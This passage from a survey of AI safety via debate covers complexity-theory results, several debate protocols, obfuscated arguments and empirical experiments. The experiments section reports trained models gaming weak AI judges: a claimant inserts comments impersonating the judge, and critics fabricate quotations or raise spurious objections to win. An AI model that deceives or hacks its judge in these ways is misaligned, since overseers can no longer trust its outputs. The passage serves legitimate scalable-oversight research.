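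| Statements | What the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Whether there is a proof that the judge can check | NP |
| Two | Whether some answer survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | The same kind of question, with n alternating statements | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Any question a computer can answer using polynomial memory | PSPACE |

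For example, a judge who can compare any two holiday destinations can find the best one from just two statements, without seeing a full list. The claimant names a destination, and if it isn't the best, the challenger names a better one and wins.

PSPACE is a large class because a computer can reuse its memory, so it can run for an exponentially long time without needing much memory. The class includes the question of who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Two strong debaters can settle this question by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

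Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters leads to the right answer. A weak judge can settle a dispute about a long computation if the debaters repeatedly halve it. The claimant describes the computer's memory halfway through, and the challenger says which half of the run contains an error. They repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

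Most computer scientists believe that extra statements enlarge the set of questions a debate can settle, though nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge carries out its program without mistakes.

### Limiting the debaters' work

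The 2018 result may require an honest debater to do more work than it can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds the requirement that an honest debater be able to win without doing much more work than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge must do much less work than either debater.

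These protocols treat human judgement as a *black box*, which gives answers without showing how it reaches them. When a debater needs to know what a person would say, it predicts the answer from its training. Only the judge asks real people, so training can involve very long computations without using much human time. After training, developers would run the debate without people and accept the claimant's answer unless the challenger pointed out a flaw.

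The table shows how the work grows, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to a person. K, explained below, measures how sensitive the result is to changes in human judgement.

| Protocol | Each honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
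| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination when human answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the simplest form of *cross-examination*, the claimant writes out every step of its work, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks that step, reading only the parts it depends on. If a system drafts a contract, a person might have to judge only one disputed passage, however long the contract is.

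Cross-examination also allows the debaters and the judge to question separate copies of each system that can't communicate. This may make lying harder, because the copies have to give consistent answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies a related option, in which the judge returns a single system to an earlier point in the conversation.

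The protocol covers only problems where a person could, with enough time, check the whole written argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as a significant sacrifice, because the claimant can no longer state a conclusion and fill in only the details that the challenger disputes. In return, the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the false step.

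### When people don't always give the same answer

Suppose a researcher asks a system whether caffeine helps students learn. The system has to review the studies and leave out any with clear methodological flaws. People may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the claimant state how likely a person is to find one in a given study. If the claimant says ¾ and the challenger objects, the judge asks human raters. The claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾.

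If nobody objects, the protocol draws a "yes" or "no" with the stated probability and moves on. To keep the claimant from controlling the draw, each side supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol keeps only the fractional part of their sum. The result is random as long as either side chose its number at random without knowing the other's.

The judge can catch a badly misstated probability, but a claimant could misstate every probability slightly. Whether this matters depends on how the review combines the judgements. Suppose the final answer is "yes" only if all 101 judgements are "yes". If the probability of each "yes" falls from 100% to 99%, the chance of a final "yes" falls from 100% to about 36%. But if the review follows the majority, and each judgement is 90% likely to be "yes", a fall to 89% makes almost no difference to the final answer.

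The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. Let δ be the largest change in the probability of "yes" on any single question, and let R and R′ be the chances of a final "yes" before and after the change. The procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if, for every possible change,

|R − R′| < Kδ.

K is 101 for the unanimous review and about 2 for the majority review. When K is small, the claimant can't change the result much with misstatements too small for the judge to catch.

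Under this condition, a claimant with a true claim can win at least 60% of the time against any challenger, and a challenger facing a false claim can keep the claimant from winning more than 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves these odds. The method saves human effort only when K² is much smaller than the number of steps.

The number of questions doesn't grow with the task, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge must detect errors of about 0.17 percentage points when K is 1, which takes about 20 million human answers for a single dispute. A tighter proof could probably reduce that number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also produced a computer-checked version of the proof with different constants.

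### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (binary digits) that a judge must read, from both the original input and everything the debaters write, to reach the right verdict.

They again use cross-examination. In the payments example, the claimant writes down all 1,023 totals from the possible splits at once. The challenger then names one that isn't the sum of the two figures below it. Naming one of the 1,023 totals takes ten bits, so the judge reads those ten bits, the disputed total and the two figures that should add up to it.

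In general, suppose a computation consists of s simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The judge then needs to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits: log₂ s to learn which operation the challenger disputes, one for the claimed result and two for its inputs. A computation with a million operations requires about 23 bits, and one with a trillion requires about 43.

No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. After reading a bit, the judge has at most two places to look next, depending on the bit's value, so a judge who reads q bits has fewer than 2^q places it could look. It must be able to look at each of the n input bits, so q has to be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. A judge who chooses where to look at random, and accepts being wrong a third of the time, can read at most three fewer bits.

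The main theorem covers far more than short computations. The questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the question's length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on n. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. The claimant writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and the challenger points to a mistake in that account.

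*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure fits the lower bound, but the number of bits the protocol needs also rises with the length of the judge's computation. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody knows if it holds when that power is limited. A person would also need more than a few bits of context to understand a disputed step in an ordinary argument.

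### Does the judge need two systems?

A theorem in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak judge can also check any PSPACE problem by questioning a single system that it doesn't trust. However, the proof needs an exact mathematical description of the problem, and nobody has one for human judgement. The theorem fails when the computation relies on a black box. Irving and colleagues' result still holds in that case, so the benefit of a second debater is that the judge can check computations that rely on a black box.

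In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can rely on a second debater. In their view, debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate allows the dishonest side to be much stronger, but it does need an opponent that wants to expose the lie and can do so.

They show that one system can be enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong answers from the black box can't change the result. Suppose a conclusion relies on 1,000 human judgements and stays the same unless at least 10% of them change. To reverse it, a system has to misreport at least 100 judgements. If the judge checks 44 at random, it will catch at least one misreported judgement about 99% of the time. The full protocols also make sure the system has combined the judgements correctly.

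The sum of the payments isn't robust, because a single false figure changes it. Random checks would almost never find that figure, but an informed challenger can point the judge to it. The informed rival had the same advantage over random requests when a licence applicant lacked one of ten documents. Chen, Kalai and Xi report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-system method can work for every computation that uses a black box. The difficult cases are those where the result depends on every answer being right.

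### Debate as an implementation problem

The halving debate translates into the terms of implementation theory as follows:

| Implementation theory | Halving debate |
|---|---|
| Planner | Whoever writes the protocol |
| State | The correct total, along with the payments that determine it |
| Wanted outcome | The judge accepts the claimant's total only if it is correct |
| Mechanism | The order of the statements and the rule for the verdict |
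| Cheap talk | Everything the two systems say |
| Hard evidence | The payment the judge looks up |
| Punishment | Losing the debate |

A claimant with a true total can guarantee itself a win, and so can a challenger facing a false total. A side that can guarantee a win gets one in every Nash equilibrium, so the verdict is right in every equilibrium, which is full implementation. This result doesn't require fines, an integer game, or subgame perfection. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* does assume subgame perfection, on the grounds that superintelligent systems would find it easy to reason that way.

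When human judgement varies, the same argument shows only that the right side wins at least 60% of the time in every equilibrium. Full implementation also concerns only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, find that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

Debate doesn't need fines here because neither side controls the evidence. In the building project, only the firm held the crucial document, so the government had to pay the firm to show it or fine it for hiding it. In the payments debate, the claimant can't stop the judge from looking up the payment it lied about. Like the defendant who held photographs of everything that survived the accident, the challenger can always refute a false claim and benefits from doing so.

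The facts also limit the debaters less than in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, where the true state determines which arguments each side can submit. In the halving debate, the claimant can give any total, whatever the true state is. Its statements prove nothing on their own and help the judge only by leading to something the judge can check.

Steps therefore overcome limits on what an agent can show in the theorems about evidence, and limits on what the judge can check in debate. The licence applicant can show only one document, and giving the planner more time to read wouldn't change that. The claimant in a debate could hand over the entire list of payments immediately, and a judge with enough time could add it up without any debate. Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about television channels has features of both. Its debaters can show only a few reports, because the judge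 has no time for more.

The number of steps differs for the same reason. In Bull and Watson, three stages are enough for partial implementation, however complicated the original game was, because one well-chosen request makes the best use of what an agent can show. A halving debate needs another split each time the list doubles in length.

Halving also resembles Ben-Porath and Lipman's sequence of claim, challenge and evidence. Some designers have combined halving with fines. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system for checking computations too demanding for a blockchain to run itself. A solver posts a result, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it. The two narrow their dispute to a small part of the computation, which the system's judges check. TrueBit punishes a solver caught cheating and makes a challenger who raises a false alarm pay for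 the wasted resources. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a related protocol is in commercial use, where it gives competing parties an incentive to be truthful.

The last step in these systems is an exact calculation that a machine can repeat, but in an AI debate it may be a person's opinion about whether a study is flawed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the judge as an efficient algorithm, but a person may get a check wrong. Suppose the judge in the payments debate gets 1% of checks wrong. An honest claimant has to pass ten additions and one look-up, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 10%. If the judge checks only the first addition the challenger disputes, and that check settles the debate, an honest claimant has to pass only one check and the risk falls to 1%.

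## What if neither debater can find the false step?

In the payments debate, the challenger knows which half of the list to dispute because it can add up both halves itself. Now suppose a claimant supports a false conclusion with 100 claims. The conclusion follows only if all of them are true, and exactly one is false. The challenger knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which claim is false. If it picks a claim at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge confirms the claim and the claimant wins.

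Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), use the term *obfuscated argument* for an argument with a false step that neither debater can find. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. They developed rules against several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity, but found none that worked against obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so it isn't clear how often a better challenger would have won.

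The claimant doesn't need to know where the error is either. To defend a false conclusion F, it can pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false. It can then split each claim again with a new uncertain statement. To defend A, for example, it can pick a statement B and claim both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A is true". Split this way, a true claim becomes two true ones, and a false claim becomes one true and one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and any of them could be the single false one.

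Prime numbers give a cleaner example. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest claimant can say that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into 100 ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, at most two of these claims are false. Both debaters can run the test and see that at least one claim is false, but the challenger can't tell which one without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They saw no similar explanation that the honest side could give in the physics arguments.

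### Why not distrust every long argument?

An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. An expert may know the answer from experience, but a layperson may only be able to follow a much longer argument for it. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest arguments, one tree of claims had about 30 when it was less than half complete. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

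The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases:

| | False conclusion | True conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 99 true, one false | 100 true |
| Claimant's position | All the claims are true | All the claims are true |
| Challenger's position | One is false, but it can't tell which | One is false, but it can't tell which |
| Chance that one random check finds an error | 1% | 0% |

Suppose the judge first thinks the two cases are equally likely. If the judge checks one random claim and finds it true, the probability that the conclusion is false falls only from 50% to 49.7%. After 50 claims have been checked and found true, it is still one in three. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false claim, the judge must check 95 of the 100, and debate is supposed to save the judge that work.

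### Which assumption has failed?

The full implementation theorems for evidence mostly assume that the agents know the state, and that some agent holds evidence against any lie that matters. The first assumption fails here, because the state includes the truth of all 100 claims and the challenger knows only that the conclusion is false. Evidence against the false claim still exists, since the judge would reject that claim if the challenger pointed to it. It is as if the defendant in the injury trial had a photograph of every surviving item, each in a sealed envelope, and had time to open only one.

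A challenger can be certain that a conclusion is false and still know almost nothing about where the argument for it fails. The buyer and seller had a different problem, because they were almost sure of the facts and it was their small doubts that disrupted the mechanism.

Earlier debate protocols avoid the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, or by making the claimant write out every step for the challenger to check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in *MA*. These are problems where someone can write out a full proof of reasonable length that the judge can check quickly with the help of random choices.

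But a full proof may be far too long, because an AI system can rely on shortcuts that people can't judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, models this with two black boxes, one for human judgement and one for the AI's own intuition. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and a person could accept each step only after reading 1,000 more steps. The full argument has a million steps, but a debate that expands only one disputed step needs 2,000. This works only if the challenger knows which step to dispute.

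The post suggests letting the challenger test whether the claimant could know what it claims. In the prime number example, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the claimant whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy can't answer, the claimant probably didn't know the answers it gave about the original number. The test requires that the challenger can invent a problem along with its answer, and that the copy can't tell the invented problem from a real one. Brown-Cohen and Irving found problems for which this is too hard, and they had no precise definition of when two problems are similar enough for the test to be fair.

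### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents a protocol in which the challenger doesn't have to find the error. It becomes an *estimator*, which gives probabilities that claims are true. The claimant becomes a *prover*, which has to find mistakes in those probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" with that probability and pays the prover a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
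2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists claims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each claim, and works out which answer the draws imply. The prover gains or loses depending on how this compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
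5. The prover picks one of the claims, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with that claim in place of the question.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the draw.

Let p be the estimator's probability for a claim, and let v be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Let s be +1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. The prover's reward for the round is

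w × s × (v − p),

where w is a weight that rises from round to round. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Now take the false conclusion with 100 supporting claims. The estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. It then gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each claim a probability of 99%. These numbers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. The prover then picks a claim and says that 99% is too low. If it can't locate the false claim either, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. With a weight of 1, its average reward is

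0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover also does not get the starting reward it would have received for answering truthfully. When neither side can find the error, the prover now wins nothing, whereas under the older rules it won.

### Which true arguments survive?

The estimator can use the same numbers against a true conclusion that depends on 100 true claims. An honest prover knows that every claim is true, but it gains only 0.01 whichever one it picks. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend so delicately on each claim.

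An argument is *ρ-stable* if the following holds for every ε. Whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of changing from true to false or the reverse,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

even if the changes occur together in the most damaging way. For the argument that needs all 100 claims, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each claim can be enough to overturn the conclusion for certain.

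By contrast, if a review covers 90 studies, 60 of them find that a drug works, and the majority decides, the conclusion can be overturned only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. An estimator that denies the conclusion must therefore assign the 60 studies an average doubt of at least ¼, so ρ is 4. The honest prover can pick the study with the most exaggerated doubt and gain at least ¼.

The prover may have to break claims up several times, and the argument must be stable each time. An estimator that starts with a wrong probability can keep the error until the last round, where the judge exposes it, or correct it earlier, in which case its new probabilities won't match its old ones. The weight w grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that the prover gains more when the error is exposed than it had lost before.

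With d levels of claims below the original question, the theorem has two parts:

- If an honest prover can answer every claim in a ρ-stable argument, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. The estimator needs more computing power to make η smaller.

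With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest prover gets at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly gets at most 0.0125 plus η, so the honest prover gets more if η is small enough.

The second part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't escape it by choosing a delicate argument. But an honest prover with only a delicate argument may lose. The protocol therefore errs by rejecting true conclusions, which is safer than accepting false ones.

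The 2026 revision corrects an error in the first version of this theorem by changing the definition of stability. The definition now uses the probability of each claim on its own instead of its probability given the other claims.

### An estimator for every liar

The result uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader (here, the prover) commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply to it. If the prover's arguments are almost always stable and it can almost always answer the claims in them, then it answers almost all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. This result is close to full implementation, but for a narrower kind of equilibrium than Nash.

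The order matters because the estimator's winning reply depends on how the prover lies. One prover may hide its errors in long calculations and another in obscure citations, and the estimator needs different probabilities to beat each. If the prover changes its method during training, the estimator has to learn a new reply.

The theorem also doesn't give a way to find that reply. The proof builds the estimator by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers and correcting them whenever the prover could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time. The proof shows only that the finished estimator would be fairly small, so ordinary training would have to find it another way.

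"Fairly small" also assumes that the prover lists only a few claims at a time. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each list, and this factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten. So the prover couldn't present all 90 drug studies at once, and would need to divide them into small groups without making the argument unstable.

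Finally, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It gives a reason to expect training to produce good answers, but a single debate can still reward the wrong side.

### Picking claims by their weight

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limitations for the same class of stable arguments. The claimant lists supporting claims and says whether each is true. The challenger then either shows that the argument is too delicate, in which case the claimant loses at once, or picks one of the claims at random for the claimant to break up next. At the last step, the judge checks a single claim, and the claimant wins if it was right about whether that claim is true.

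The challenger chooses the odds using *fractional block sensitivity*, which measures how thinly a liar can spread the errors needed to overturn a conclusion. Each claim is assigned a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the claims that meets this requirement, and it equals the ρ in the stability condition.

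Overturning the drug review's conclusion takes errors in at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies, so a weight of 1/15 for each study is enough, and the total is 60/15 = 4. When a conclusion needs all 100 claims, a single error overturns it, so each claim needs a weight of 1 and the total is 100.

The challenger picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the errors weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the challenger picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, it catches a false conclusion with probability at least

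1/ρ^d.

If each claim splits into 90 at the next level and ρ is 4, three levels produce 729,000 claims at the bottom, but a single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. An honest claimant never loses, so the developer can repeat the debate and reject the answer after any loss. About 300 debates are enough to catch a false answer 99% of the time.

Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for the claimant here, meaning it is a best choice whatever the challenger does. Li and colleagues describe the challenger's prescribed play as dominant too, although a challenger that knew a particular liar's habits could do better in a single debate. After enough repetitions, a challenger using the prescribed odds beats any liar almost every time, without having to study its opponent. This guarantee holds for each question separately.

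The protocol gives up the main advantage of an informed opponent. Unlike the rival who could name a licence applicant's missing document, this challenger chooses its questions at random. It has to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which claims are false.

### Could a cleverer protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that it couldn't do much better if debaters and judges can only put questions to human judgement and see the answers. Suppose that ρ is the sensitivity at every one of d levels, and that all the questions at the bottom are different. Any method that is wrong with probability at most ε must then ask at least

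(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 10% chance of error, this means at least 52 questions. The sensitivity protocol needs about 150 to catch a lie with the same reliability.

The proof gives the judge every advantage, including an honest challenger and a view of the entire argument. A liar can still spread the errors so thinly that a smaller number of questions would probably miss them. The count includes questions the challenger answers itself by predicting what people would say. The result is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which asks people very few questions but requires a challenger that can check every step.

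Barnes and Christiano had informally reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They suspected that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument was short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Li and colleagues prove this, assuming that human judgement is a black box.

### Does human judgement have to be a black box?

A proof *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved can consult the same black box, called an *oracle*. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues report that UK AISI's alignment team considers this property essential for any interactive proof meant for AI safety, because developers can ask people questions but have no formula for their answers.

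Debate passes this test, unlike the proof that a judge can check any PSPACE problem by questioning one system. That proof replaces "true" and "false" with 1 and 0, and "and" with multiplication, and the judge then asks for the value of the resulting formula at other numbers. A person can say whether a study has a flaw, but a version of that question with 17 in place of "true" has no sensible answer.

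Chen and colleagues accept the requirement, but their results for robust computations show that meeting it doesn't always take two debaters. Li and colleagues note that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. If at least 10% of the answers must change to overturn a conclusion, ρ is at most 10. Both approaches therefore suit the same kind of argument, and neither needs an opponent that knows where the lie is.

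Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by adding redundancy, such as asking several people each question and following the majority. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't help when an argument needs all 100 claims to be true. With three answers per claim, a liar has to misreport two answers out of 300 instead of one out of 100, so a random check is even less likely to find a lie.

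They also give a protocol that needs only one query when the black box follows a polynomial of limited degree. A database can have this form if the judge can look up extra values calculated from its entries, but nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a polynomial.

Li and colleagues instead conclude from their lower bound that if treating people as black boxes limits every protocol in this way, further progress requires relaxing that assumption. They don't expect the classical methods to carry over, because a judge would essentially need to read the code behind human judgement, but a weaker assumption might be enough. Chen and colleagues propose studying black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn to predict. Li and colleagues also ask whether a challenger could use its own ability to solve the claimant's problems, an ability their protocol doesn't use.

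### Questions without a guarantee

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of what these protocols don't cover, because one false step can ruin a proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the less exact claims. That wouldn't help with a long legal or engineering argument that depends on every step but has no formal language to be written in.

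Some knowledge doesn't come from step-by-step arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that a model may have learned an answer from patterns in a huge number of examples, as an experienced physicist senses which approach to a problem will work. The model can be right without being able to give reasons a judge could check. Both new protocols, however, assume that an honest debater can find a stable argument and answer every claim in it.

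The judge also has to recognise when a list of claims would settle the question, and correctly answer the claims that aren't broken down further. Neither protocol corrects a mistake that people make consistently, and a prover might hide information in the claims it chooses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires more than a protocol without obfuscated arguments. It also requires evidence that the debaters don't deliberately avoid well-rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

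## Do AI debaters behave as the theory predicts?

The theorems describe debaters that have already found their best strategies. A trained model has only the strategies that training strengthened, and the judge's mistakes may have strengthened the wrong ones. Some researchers test debate by having existing models argue and counting how often a judge picks the right answer. Others train models on the judge's verdicts and measure whether their answers improve.

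These tests compare debate with baselines such as *direct answering*, in which the judge gets no help, and *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In many experiments, that AI has to defend its answer even when it is wrong.

### Quotations from a hidden story

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote, which the experimenters check against the text. A checked quotation is hard evidence, because debaters can withhold passages but can't fabricate them.

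Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported better results with longer debates between skilled people, which helped judges more than consultancy did. Debates between copies of GPT-4 were not effective in that study, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that AI debaters could help weaker judges, and helped them more when selected for persuasiveness.

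But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a model trained by debating itself about stories the judge could not see. Judges became significantly more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but not as consultants did. An earlier study had found that stronger consultants made the judge less accurate, but that study's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. Because they assigned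 debaters the wrong answer half the time, their experiment shows that training can help a judge choose between two answers, but not that it leads a model to choose true ones.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat direct answering.

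Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, and showed the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. A critic read the answer and decided whether to agree with it. The table gives the gain over consultancy in percentage points, on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly. The last column shows how often, among correct verdicts, the judge worked something out for itself.

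| Debater and judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
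| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.

The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap in general ability, but debate helped only the Qwen pair, so that gap doesn't explain these results. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory. The judge gains nothing from listening to a critic that can't refute a lie, and a refutation the judge doesn't check is only cheap talk.

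People may make better use of debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after, while consultancy produced no improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models were much more accurate than the people at the start, so they had less room to improve.

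The debaters in this experiment had no checked quotations. If they could have argued equally well for either statement, people would have learned nothing from them, so the truth must have affected how well they argued. One possible reason is that current models tend to favour true statements. The experimenters had to tell both debaters to stick to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect in its title on subjective questions. Tests with untrained debaters may therefore make debate look more effective than it is, since training a model only to win could remove the dishonest side's handicap.

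### What happens when models train to win

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both claimant and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training in the experiment. The claimant wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The claimant's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the remaining share. The experimenters knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

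| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The difference of two percentage points is small. Without a critic, the claimant's reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference because a developer who didn't know the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

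The critic was less honest than these results suggest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned more when the claimant lost. The theory predicts this too. In the payments debate, a challenger facing a true total loses whether it objects or not, but its objections do no harm because the judge checks them correctly. The judge in this experiment was easier to mislead. Without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew long and it won almost every debate, so the experimenters limited them to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) saw something similar on easier mathematics problems, where the claimant became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

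The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, even though the judge could see the solution. A quotation is hard evidence only if somebody checks it. The early experiments checked quotations automatically, but here the judge had to check them, and it was easily swayed.

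A critic may also identify the correct answer and still fail to convince the judge. In another test, the experimenters used the true answers to reward critics. Critics that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but those that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. Evidence theory, however, assumes that a refutation works as soon as an agent presents it.

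### Do more rounds help?

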